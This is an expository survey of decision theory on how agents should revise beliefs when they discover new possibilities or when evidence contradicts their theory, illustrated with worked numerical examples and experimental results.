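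If the agent discovers a possibility by seeing it happen, its past observations can help it set the new probabilities. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) connects reverse Bayesianism with rules for sampling objects of unknown kinds, such as new species. Under one of these, De Morgan's rule, a kind that has appeared n times in N observations of t kinds has a probability of (n + 1)/(N + t + 1). If 13 of 18 similar ports opened on time and 5 opened late, the probabilities are 14/21 for "on time", 6/21 for "late" and 1/21 for something new. If a revolution then ruins the nineteenth port, the probabilities become 14/23 for "on time", 6/23 for "late", 2/23 for another revolution and 1/23 for something else. The ratio of "on time" to "late" is still 7 to 3, and the rule also determines the probability of another revolution. The rule doesn't help an investor who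 has only heard that revolutions are possible, since their record contains none.

A discovery can also show that something the agent considered possible is not. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the 2013 result to cover cases where discovering a new consequence rules out some old states.

### New ideas that bear on old possibilities

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that reverse Bayesianism fails whenever the new idea is evidence about the old possibilities. In one of their examples, someone knows that a cinema is showing a French or German film and wonders whether it is a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to them that the language might be easy or hard to follow. They know the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the language is probably easy, and they associate easy language with thrillers.

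Suppose the person first gives "thriller" and "comedy" a probability of 0.5 each. They then give easy language a probability of 0.8, and think that 70% of easy films and 20% of hard ones are thrillers. The probability of a thriller is now 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The ratio of thriller to comedy has changed from 1:1 to 3:2, which doesn't seem irrational.

In their other examples, people discover a new possibility. A person sees their partner, who is supposed to be working late, enter their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Someone then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship. Similarly, Einstein's special theory of relativity changed physicists' relative confidence in hypotheses about the speed of light that they had already considered.

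In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) uses two cases to raise a different problem. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You assign credence 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the second, you are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. Then you realise that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Mahtani doesn't specify how much credence the new possibility should get, so the 0.2 in this table is only an illustration.

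| Case | Before | After | Ratio that stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| shower | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | landlord to Bob |
| coin | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 | heads to tails |

Before the discovery, "the singer is a tenant" has the same probability as "Bob", and "tails" has the same probability as "lion", so the two cases look identical. Afterwards, the probability of "tenant" should rise to 0.6, but that of "tails" should stay at 0.5.

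Applying reverse Bayesianism to every pair of propositions gives the new possibility a probability of zero in both cases. In the shower case, for example, "landlord" would have to stay as probable as both "tenant" and "Bob", which leaves no probability for the other tenant. In earlier work, Steele and Stefánsson restricted the rule to pairs for which the discovery is evidentially irrelevant. This allows the right answer in the shower case but not in the coin case. "Heads" and "lion" both exclude Stonehenge, so by their definition the discovery is irrelevant to that pair, and both probabilities must fall to 0.4. The agent would then pay up to $0.60 for a $1 ticket on tails, although the coin is fair. Mahtani concludes that no restriction based on the form of the old credences can be right in both cases.

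### Can the rule be saved?

Richard Bradley endorsed the rule in his 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, arguing that discovering that one's categories were too coarse is not in itself a reason to change one's credences in them. He returns to the subject in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (2022), in response to critics. The book's principle seems right, but the cinema-goer has a further reason to change their credences, because something they already knew about the owner now bears on the genre.

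A defender of the rule could therefore divide the change into two steps. The cinema-goer first becomes aware of the language question and keeps the probability of "thriller" at 0.5, then revises it to 0.6 in light of what they already know. Steele and Stefánsson call this artificial, since nothing seems to prompt the second step. Their objection is hasty in this example, because the second step applies old evidence to a new distinction. But dividing the change this way does make the rule less useful, because most of the change then happens in the second step, which the rule doesn't cover.

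Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also proposes two stages, but separates them differently. The agent first works out how its set of possibilities has changed, then extends its credences to the new set. He argues that Mahtani's cases show we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. This seems the most promising defence. If you treat Stonehenge as a division of "tails" and the other tenant as an additional person, keeping the old ratios gives the right answer both times. Classifying the cases this way requires knowledge of coins and flats, which the credences alone don't provide.

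Chloé de Canson regards awareness growth as becoming better able to tell possibilities apart, so that every discovery is a refinement. If the agent already has a catch-all, a new possibility is part of it. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, gives an example with balls in an urn. The agent gives red a probability of 1/2, blue 1/4 and "some new colour" 1/4. After a green ball turns up, the agent may keep the old probabilities of red and blue, not just their ratio, and divide the last 1/4 into 1/16 for green and 3/16 for further colours. But a catch-all wouldn't help the cinema-goer, because their old categories already covered every film they were considering.

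Mahtani's own explanation is that agents have attitudes towards possibilities they aren't thinking about. Suppose you meet another tenant at Bob's flat. You won't be very surprised if this is your first visit and the flat looks communal, but you will be astonished if you have often stayed there and know both residents well. In both cases you had consciously considered only Bob and the landlord, so something else must explain the difference. If you had a credence in the other tenant all along, and some evidence brought it to mind, ordinary conditionalisation can explain how your credences change. This works well for things that have slipped someone's mind, but Mahtani does not extend it to radically new concepts, such as the concept of AIDS for a doctor in the 1940s.

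In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew tries to extend the usual arguments for conditionalisation to awareness growth. He finds that arguments which agree about new evidence support different norms for awareness growth, and concludes that rationality constrains the response to a new possibility much less than the response to new evidence.

The sure-loss argument is weaker here, as a pair of bets shows. Before thinking of revolutions, the investor accepts a bet that wins $3 if the port opens on time and loses $7 if it opens late, which is fair at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. After the discovery, the investor assigns probability 0.4 to each of these outcomes and 0.2 to a revolution, so a bet that loses $5 if the port opens on time and wins $5 if it opens late is now fair. Together the bets lose $2 whether the port opens on time or late, and break even in a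 revolution. But a bookmaker could plan this only by knowing in advance that the investor would think of a revolution and which way the ratio of the two original probabilities would then move. The investor knew neither, so they could not have avoided the loss by planning better.

### A little doubt about the prior

Schipper shows that an agent can appear to break the rule while applying it at every step. Suppose the agent is 99% confident in a prior that gives p and not-p a probability of 1/2 each, and 1% confident in another that gives p 2/3 and not-p 1/3. Following a model by Pietro Ortoleva, Schipper has the agent act on the prior it trusts most, so at first it treats p and not-p as equally likely.

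The agent then becomes aware of a second question, q. It must now extend each prior to the four combinations of p and q, and the rule allows many extensions. Suppose the agent considers 100 extensions of the first prior and divides its 99% confidence equally among them, so that each gets 0.99%. It considers only one extension of the second prior, which assigns 3/6 to "p and q" and 1/6 to each of the other combinations, and which keeps the full 1%. The agent now trusts this extension most, so it acts as if p were twice as likely as not-p, whereas before it acted as if they were equally likely. With more extensions of the first prior, the same thing can happen however small the agent's initial confidence in the second prior is.

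The result depends heavily on the agent acting on a single prior. An agent that averaged the two priors would give p a probability of about 0.502 both before and after the discovery. It is also odd that a prior should lose influence just because the agent can think of more ways to extend it. Schipper says one can read the result as a criticism of reverse Bayesianism or as a generalisation of it for discoveries that shake an agent's confidence in its whole outlook.

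He also expects the rule to become more important in economics, because many results about contracts depend on ratios of probabilities. In a contract, however, the other party may have a motive for mentioning a new possibility. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) therefore applies the rule only to the types of opponent that the newly aware party can't rule out, given what the opponent has chosen to reveal.

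### Expecting to discover something

An agent can often foresee that its awareness will grow without knowing what it will discover. London and Mohseni describe two principles that Steele and Stefánsson propose for such agents. *Awareness reflection* requires the agent's present credence to equal the average of the credences it expects to have after its awareness grows. *Preference awareness reflection* requires the agent not to expect its ranking of the options to change.

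Suppose the investor is about to read a history of Haiti. They think there is a 30% chance that it will mention something new that lowers their credence in "on time" to 0.5. Otherwise they expect to keep their credence of 0.7. Their expected credence after reading is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64, so under awareness reflection they should either lower their credence to 0.64 now or expect it to rise if the book contains nothing new. Foreseeable discoveries should therefore not shift the investor's credence on average, although a particular discovery may shift it a lot. The principle does not cover discoveries that the investor did not anticipate even in this general sense.

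An agent may stop preferring a plan even if it satisfies both principles. The investor may expect to keep preferring the port but still see a 5% chance of discovering something that would make them want to withdraw. If that happens, a five-year contract will bind them to an act they no longer prefer. The forum post *Open-minded updatelessness* points out that the earlier an agent commits, the less time it has had to think, and the more likely such a discovery is. The post is about advanced AI systems, which might commit to a bargaining policy before conceiving of what the other side considers fair.

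The obvious precaution is to avoid irreversible commitments, for example by including a clause that lets the investor withdraw. This has a greater downside in bargaining, where a commitment is often valuable because the agent can't go back on it.

### Discovering what one's options contain

London and Mohseni relax reverse Bayesianism for agents who, like the arborist with the orange, reflect on their own options. They allow an agent's probability for an option as a whole to change when the agent divides the option more finely, as long as the agent doesn't expect that probability to rise or fall on average.

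Their theorem on the value of such reflection assumes that reflection has no cost. If each round has a cost and the expected gains keep shrinking towards zero, the agent should continue as long as the next gain at least covers the cost. With gains of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and a cost of 0.8 per round, it should stop after three rounds, for a net gain of 4.6.

Reflection can also resolve a conflict between values that the agent can't weigh against each other. Suppose telling a friend the truth scores 8 for honesty and 3 for compassion, while saying nothing scores 4 and 7. The agent then realises it could tell the truth bluntly, scoring 8 and −2, or gently, scoring 8 and 8. If the agent had been equally likely to do it either way, the original scores of 8 and 3 are the averages of these. But telling the truth gently beats saying nothing on both values, so the agent no longer has to decide how much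 honesty is worth in terms of compassion. London and Mohseni prove only that such an outcome has a positive probability if the agent's uncertainty allows for it.

Their results for two parties are more surprising. In a bargaining model where one party cares only about an orange's seeds and the other only about its rind, splitting everything equally gives each party half of what it wants, while dividing the orange by parts gives each party all of it. They also prove that if one player in a small zero-sum game divides an option more finely, the expected total payoff in the best equilibrium rises above zero. This requires both players to think the newly noticed differences might not put them in direct opposition, so it does not apply to chess or poker. It also doesn't guarantee that the players will reach the best equilibrium. In all these cases the agent must be able to choose between the finer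 options, so noticing that tails may show a lion or Stonehenge doesn't help someone who can't control the coin.

### Experiments on awareness growth

Becker and colleagues tested reverse Bayesianism in two experiments. In the first, 344 people in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched a helper make 20 draws, with replacement, from an urn containing 24 balls marked "80" and 36 marked "190". The numbers were prizes in tokens, and the participants estimated the probability of each prize. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, showed everyone a ball from it marked either "15" or "375", and poured its 15 balls into the first urn. This lowered the true probabilities of the old prizes from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.32 and 0.48. The participants did not know how many balls either urn had held.

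People's estimates for the old prizes fell by about 8 to 14 percentage points on average, but the ratio between them hardly changed. The true ratio was about 0.67, and the average change in the four groups ranged from −0.039 to 0.016. The change was statistically significant in one group, where it averaged only −0.007. These figures support the rule as a description of the average participant, but only 68 of the 343 people in this comparison kept their own ratio constant. The others raised or lowered it, mostly by a little.

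The experimenters warned 193 participants that they might add new prizes, but only six of them left room for one by giving the two known prizes probabilities that added up to less than 100%. After the surprise, 27 left room for further prizes. The experimenters never asked directly about unseen prizes, so some people may just have made their numbers add up to 100%. Warned participants also demanded more for selling a draw from the original urn, about 135 to 138 tokens compared with 110. Becker and colleagues interpret this as hope rather than fear, though they note that asking for selling prices tends to produce higher values for more uncertain prospects.

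Unlike the first experiment, the second included questions about unseen colours. At the University of Warwick, 174 people each drew 30 marbles, with replacement, from each of four virtual urns containing two to four colours. After every draw they estimated the number of marbles of each colour they had seen and the number of any other colours. Across nine comparisons, the ratios between estimates for known colours did not change significantly when a new colour appeared, after correction for multiple tests. Many people left all these estimates unchanged, which an on-screen button made easy. Expectations of further colours fell with each draw, but about a third of the participants still expected another colour at the end.

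When a new colour appeared, people's combined estimate for that colour and the colours still unseen was 1.2 to 2.3 times their previous estimate for unseen colours. Becker and colleagues count this as a violation of Bayesian updating, but it may not be one, because a new colour is also evidence that the urn is more varied than it seemed. In the port example, De Morgan's rule raises the corresponding total from 1/21 to 3/23, a factor of 2.7.

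Other experiments test the axiom about risk. Ma and Schipper (2017) added outcomes to lotteries without participants having known of those outcomes beforehand, and could not reject the hypothesis that participants' attitudes to risk stayed the same. Schipper lists Araujo and Piermont (2023) as another test of the axiom. Failing to reject the hypothesis is weaker than finding evidence that it is true, and a new lottery prize is a mild discovery.

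*Testing the Maximum Entropy Approach to Awareness Growth in Bayesian Epistemology* (Fuchs, Tešić and Hahn, 2024) comes closer to the disputed cases. Participants read, for example, that a lawn was wet, which made overnight rain more likely. Some then learned that the neighbour had a sprinkler that occasionally came on by accident, and estimated the probability of rain again before finding out whether it had come on. Hearing of the sprinkler lowered their estimates, though the drop was significant only in the second experiment (288 participants, p = 0.003) and not in the first (237 participants, p = 0.16).

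Whether this is a mistake depends on what people had assumed. In an example, Fuchs and colleagues give rain a prior probability of 0.15, and suppose that the lawn is wet 99% of the time after rain and 5% of the time otherwise. Seeing a wet lawn then raises the probability of rain to about 0.78. If the 5% covers every other cause, known or unknown, hearing of a sprinkler should not change this probability. But someone whose 5% did not include sprinklers should raise it. If the sprinkler has a 1% chance of coming on and an 80% chance of then wetting the lawn, the 5% becomes about 5.8%, and the probability of rain falls to about 0.75.

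The urn experiments could not have revealed an effect like this. The experimenters made clear that the original balls were still in the urn, so the new ones carried no information about the ratio of the old. Steele and Stefánsson accept reverse Bayesianism in such cases. The results show that ordinary people can follow the rule roughly, on average, when a surprise is easy to understand and leaves everything else in place. They leave open what people do, or should do, when a discovery changes how the old possibilities relate to each other, as relativity did for physicists.

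## Replacing a theory that the evidence contradicts

Suppose a cook is certain that eggs float exactly when they are rotten. She puts an egg in water and it floats, but she cracks it open and finds that it is good. She had already considered this possibility and given it a probability of zero, unlike the investor, who had never thought of revolutions. She can't conditionalise on what she saw, because that would mean dividing by zero, but she still has to decide what to do with the next egg that floats.

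### Changing as little as possible

An obvious response is to keep as much of the old theory as the evidence allows. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, made this idea precise, and logicians call the result AGM after its inventors. The agent's theory is a deductively closed set of sentences, K. To accept a sentence p that contradicts K, the agent removes just enough for K to stop implying not-p, then adds p and everything that follows:

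K * p = (K ÷ not-p) + p,

where * stands for revision, ÷ for removal and + for addition.

There is usually more than one way to remove just enough of a theory to make it consistent with the evidence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* entry, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as separate beliefs, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, but Bob now expects her not to.

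Abe and Bob's old theory left only one state open, and the news rules it out. Two other states fit the news, one where Smith votes for the subsidy and one where she doesn't. Abe treats the first as closer to the old theory, and Bob treats the second as closer. Adam Grove proved in 1988 that following the full set of AGM rules amounts to ranking all states by how close they are to the theory, then moving to the closest ones that fit the evidence.

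The AGM rules put very few limits on the ranking, and even allow all the states outside the old theory to tie. An agent with that ranking who heard the news about the party would keep only the news and its consequences, and would give up every other belief, including any about who wrote *Hamlet*. Gärdenfors suggested giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power, which usually means keeping laws of nature and dropping particular facts. This would lead the cook to doubt that her egg floated. That is reasonable if she only glanced at the water, but not if she watched the egg for a minute.

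AGM also requires the agent to accept whatever it is told, though later versions let the agent reject a report that conflicts with better-established beliefs. AGM covers only one revision, because it doesn't specify how the agent should rank possible states by plausibility afterwards. Darwiche and Pearl proposed in 1997 that accepting p should preserve the order among states where p is true and the order among states where it is false, but logicians still disagree about how to combine the two groups into one ranking.

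A contradictory theory that is closed under logical consequence contains every sentence, so it doesn't separate the beliefs worth keeping from the rest. Some logicians therefore work with a list of basic beliefs that need not be closed. Magellan could then drop whichever of his three beliefs about streets he trusts least.

### Testing the prior

AGM produces a new theory but no probabilities, so the agent can't use it to calculate expected utilities. *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva 2012) gives the agent several priors and a credibility for each. The agent acts on the most credible prior. When it learns that an event has happened, it conditionalises that prior as usual if the prior gave the event a probability above some threshold. Otherwise it multiplies each prior's credibility by the probability that prior gave the event, adopts the prior with the highest product, and conditionalises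 it on the event.

Ortoleva's motivating case is an investor surprised by a financial crisis. Here is a version with made-up numbers and a threshold of 0.05.

| | Calm prior | Fragile prior |
|---|---|---|
| credibility | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| probability of a crash this year | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| probability of a quick recovery after a crash | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| credibility × probability of a crash | 0.018 | 0.030 |

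The investor starts with the calm prior, which gives a crash a probability of 0.02. When the market crashes, the calm prior fails the test because 0.02 is below the threshold, and the investor switches to the fragile prior because it has the higher product. A ticket that pays $100 if the market recovers quickly is now worth $30 to them, whereas conditionalising the calm prior would have made it worth $80. A prior that fails the test isn't always replaced. If the credibilities had been 0.95 and 0.05, the products would have been 0.019 and 0.015, and the investor would have kept the calm prior.

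The procedure still works if the calm prior gives a crash a probability of zero. The product for that prior is then zero, and the investor moves to the fragile prior without dividing by anything. This works only if at least one prior on the list gives the event a positive probability, which Ortoleva assumes.

The main axiom behind the rule concerns circular reactions to news. Suppose learning A would make the agent certain of B, learning B would make it certain of C, and learning C would make it certain of A. The agent must then have the same preferences after learning A as after learning C. The rule describes an agent exactly when the agent's preferences satisfy this axiom and standard axioms for expected utility.

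A standard Bayesian would average the two priors instead of picking one. After the crash, the priors would have weights of 0.375 and 0.625, and the ticket would be worth about $49. If it cost $45, the Bayesian would buy it and Ortoleva's investor would not. Ortoleva replies that working out the predictions of every model takes effort, and that people like simple theories. These reasons support the rule more as a description of how investors behave than as advice to them.

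### Beliefs held in reserve

A *conditional probability system* takes conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them by division. For every event F that contains at least one state, it includes a probability function P_F, which gives the agent's beliefs on learning F. These functions must satisfy two conditions:

- P_F(F) = 1.
- If H is part of G and G is part of F, then P_F(H) = P_G(H) · P_F(G).

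When P_F(G) is positive, dividing by it gives ordinary conditionalisation. When it is zero, both sides of the equation are zero whatever P_G is, so the system can supply new beliefs for that case.

With finitely many states, one can think of the system as a stack of layers. The agent uses the highest layer that contains a state compatible with the evidence. The cook's might look like this:

| Layer | State | Probability within the layer |
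|---|---|---|
| top | floats, rotten | 0.2 |
| top | sinks, good | 0.8 |
| reserve | floats, good | 0.9 |
| reserve | sinks, rotten | 0.1 |

Suppose a friend opens an egg and tells her only that the float test got it wrong. She then moves to the reserve layer and assigns probability 0.9 to the egg being good. The layers work like AGM's ranking with probabilities added. *When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013) formalizes this link for finite sets of states.

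Roger Myerson brought conditional probability systems into game theory in 1986. As *Inertial Updating* (2023) explains, game theorists need them because any move that departs from the expected strategies has probability zero, and the other players must still react to it. Unlike Ortoleva's rule, a conditional probability system follows Bayes' rule for every event with positive probability, however small, so an investor who used one would keep the calm prior after the crash.

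### When an act reveals a causal mistake

In these examples, the agent gets the evidence whatever it does. But an agent's acts often determine what it sees, so a mistaken theory can lead it to avoid the acts that would expose the mistake. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study this in *Unintended Consequences*, using an agent that is unsure what causes what.

A causal model in their sense has a list of variables and an equation for each one that gives its value in terms of the others. The equations may also include chance factors from outside the model, whose probabilities the agent knows. An act combines an *intervention*, which sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged, with a choice of which variables to observe.

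The agent spreads its probability over several such models. After it acts and makes an observation o, it multiplies its probability for each model M by π(M, o), the probability of o if M is true, and rescales, as in Bayes' rule. If every model it takes seriously gives o a probability of zero, the observation is *inexplicable*. The agent then uses the reserve beliefs in its conditional probability system about the models that could have produced o, and updates them in the same way. Halpern and colleagues regard these reserve beliefs as a modeller's description of how the agent would react, not as something it has consciously worked out.

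The agent judges each act by its immediate utility plus the discounted value of what the agent expects to learn from it. A *steady state* is a set of beliefs and an act such that the act is best given the beliefs, and nothing the act can actually lead to would change those beliefs. An agent in a steady state repeats the same act forever.

In the first example, the governor of a city in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects the bounty to make people hunt snakes, but has not considered that they might also breed them. The snake population can be 0, 1 or 2. His payoff falls by 2 for each unit of population, and by 1 if he pays the bounty.

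| Act | What the governor expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| offer the bounty | population 0, utility −1 | population 2, utility −5 |
| offer no bounty | population 1, utility −2 | population 1, utility −2 |

He offers the bounty because −1 is better than −2. His model gives a population of 2 a probability of zero, so he falls back on his reserve beliefs. In the example these favour the true model, so he withdraws the bounty and reaches a steady state. He discovers his error only because the mistaken model made offering the bounty look attractive. If the bounty had cost him 3, he would never have offered it, and what he observed each year would have been consistent with that model.

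The good outcome also depends on which alternative theories he has available, because an observation that his theory can't explain shows that the theory is wrong but not which theory should replace it. Suppose he instead concluded that snakes were coming in from the countryside, and that without the bounty the population would rise to 3, for a utility of −6. He would keep the bounty, see a population of 2 every year as expected, and remain at −5.

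The second example is a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that otherwise the sun will not rise. They expect a utility of 9 if they perform it and 0 if they don't. The sun comes up every morning, as their theory predicts. Skipping the ritual once would show them their mistake, but they are certain the sun would not rise, so they expect to learn nothing from skipping it.

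A small doubt about their theory could be enough reason to skip the ritual once. Suppose that a sunny day is worth 10 without the ritual and 9 with it, and that they value each day 1% less than the one before. Performing the ritual forever is worth 900. If their theory is false, skipping it today is worth 1,000, because they need never perform it again. If their theory is true, they lose one day and then go back to the ritual, for a total of 891. They should therefore try skipping it if they think the chance that their theory is false is above about 8%.

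### An agent that expects to be surprised

The tribe might suspect that their theory is incomplete without having any alternative in mind. Halpern and colleagues represent such an agent by adding two quantities. One is ξ(a), the probability that act a will lead to something inexplicable. The other is v*, the agent's guess at the total value of having its theory overturned. The value of an act becomes

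ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (value of the act if nothing inexplicable happens).

If the tribe puts v* at 1,000 and thinks that only skipping the ritual could surprise them, they should skip it when the chance of a surprise is above about 8%, as before. If v* is 950, the chance has to be above about 15%. This assumes that one uneventful test would end their suspicion. The agent also revises ξ, so a steady state now requires its expectation of surprise to stay the same too.

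Like the value of Karni and Vierø's catch-all, v* is a value for something the agent can't describe, and the theory doesn't determine it. A tribe that expected nothing good from a discovery would keep performing the ritual no matter how likely a surprise seemed.

### Settling, cycling and staying wrong

Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent always ends in a steady state if chance plays no part and the agent's system includes the true model. This is because each change of mind eliminates at least one model, and there are only finitely many. The steady state may still be mistaken, like the tribe's.

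When outcomes are random, the agent may never settle on a choice. In another of their examples, an agent repeatedly chooses left or right and either succeeds or fails. It considers two models, one in which right succeeds 75% of the time and left 50%, and one in which these figures are swapped. In fact both succeed 50% of the time. While the agent chooses right, its results look like those predicted by the model that favours left. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of right by 1.5 and each failure halves them, so ten of each reduce the odds to about 6% of what they were. The agent eventually switches to left, where its results favour the other model, and it goes on switching forever. Either model can explain any single result, so the agent never turns to its reserve beliefs.

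Economists call such an agent's set of hypotheses a *misspecified model*, because it doesn't contain the truth. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that if the agent learns by Bayes' rule from evidence it can't influence, its beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) illustrate this with a fair coin in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. If the agent considers only probabilities of heads of 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, it becomes certain of 0.6. If it considers only 0.25 and 0.75, which are equally close to the truth, it swings forever between near-certainty of 0.25 and near-certainty of 0.75.

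*Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) defines an equilibrium for an agent whose acts affect the evidence it sees. In this equilibrium, the agent's act is best given its beliefs, and the agent gives weight only to the hypotheses that best fit the evidence the act produces. If the agent's acts settle down, they settle on such an equilibrium. The best-fitting hypothesis may still fit badly, whereas in Halpern and colleagues' steady state the agent's beliefs can explain everything it sees.

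In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a person's average output is (ability + effort) × return, and they overestimate their ability while trying to learn the return. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that their ability and the return are both 1, but they are certain that their ability is 2. If effort a costs a²/2, the best effort equals the return. If they start with the correct belief about the return, they choose an effort of 1, expect an output of 3 and get 2. They conclude that the return is only 2/3 and work less. At that effort they get 1.67, from which they infer a return of 0.625. They eventually replace their correct belief with a return of about 0.62 and choose the same level of effort. Their average output is then 1.62, as they expect.

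In another example, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and would sell 34 units at the low price or 2 at the high one. The monopolist thinks that demand falls in a straight line but considers only lines that are too flat. After selling 34 units at 2, the monopolist expects to sell 10 units at 10, for a revenue of 100 instead of 68. The monopolist raises the price, sells only 2 units, and learns that the low price was better. The monopolist keeps switching forever, but the share of time spent at each price settles, with the high price charged one time in 36. Average revenue is about 66.7, only slightly less than the 68 from always charging 2.

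An act lasts only as long as the evidence it produces keeps supporting it. Suppose there are finitely many acts and outcomes, and the agent's beliefs are close enough to the hypotheses that best fit an act's results. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack proved in 2021 that the act is then reliably stable if and only if it is better than every other act under each of those hypotheses.

The size of an error in a theory is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Frick, Iijima and Ishii describe a person who judges their own ability from their successes but slightly underestimates how often people succeed by luck. As the person becomes more certain of their ability, they make less effort, so their results depend less on ability, and they mistake the lucky successes they didn't expect for evidence of talent. Even if the original error was tiny, they end up certain that they have the highest ability they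 considered possible, whatever their actual ability.

The case for Bayes' rule is also weaker when none of the hypotheses is true. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that some other ways of updating can then do better.

### When to give up a theory

The clearest sign that a theory needs replacing is an observation to which it gave a probability of zero, provided the agent trusts the observation more than the theory. Most failures are less obvious. The agent that keeps switching between left and right could notice that it succeeds less often than either model predicts. After it has tried each option 400 times, it will have had about 400 successes in total, while both models predict about 500. To discover this, it has to compare each model's predictions with the record, whereas Bayes' rule only compares the two models with each other.

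Endless switching is a warning, since an agent with a good theory should usually need less and less correction. But stable success is little reassurance, because the overconfident worker and the tribe will keep seeing exactly what they expect as long as they act the same way. The worker could find the error by trying an effort of 2 for a while, since their theory predicts an average output of about 2.5 and they would get 3. A cautious decision rule, like that of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, may limit the harm a wrong theory does, but the agent still has to try something different to find out that the theory is wrong.

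A theory should not be rejected just because it makes the evidence improbable. Any exact sequence of ten tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 0.1%, so a test with a 5% threshold would reject the fair-coin theory every time. Evidence counts against a theory when a rival makes the same evidence much more probable. Ortoleva's rule includes this comparison, so an agent whose prior fails his test reconsiders which prior to use and may keep the old one.

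An investor who replaces theories too readily can lose money whether or not there is a crash, even if each replacement looks sensible. Suppose a bookmaker knows that the investor will switch to the fragile prior after a crash. Before any crash, the investor pays the bookmaker $1.60 for a ticket that returns $100 if there is a crash and then a quick recovery. The investor also accepts $0.60 for promising to pay the bookmaker $30 if there is a crash. Both prices are fair under the calm prior. If there is no crash, the investor has lost $1. If there is one, the investor pays the $30, sells the ticket back for $30, which is its value under the fragile prior, and has again lost $1.

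The loss equals the 2% probability of a crash times the $50 fall in the ticket's value, from $80 to $30. If an event with a 30% probability caused the same change of mind, the sure loss would be $15. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, proves more generally that agents who almost always follow Bayes' rule are exposed only to small sure losses.

False alarms can cost more. If the calm prior is correct, there is still about an even chance of at least one crash in 35 years. After a crash, the investor would refuse to pay $50 for a ticket worth $80. A lower threshold would prevent this mistake, but an investor whose market was fragile would then keep paying up to $80 for tickets worth $30.
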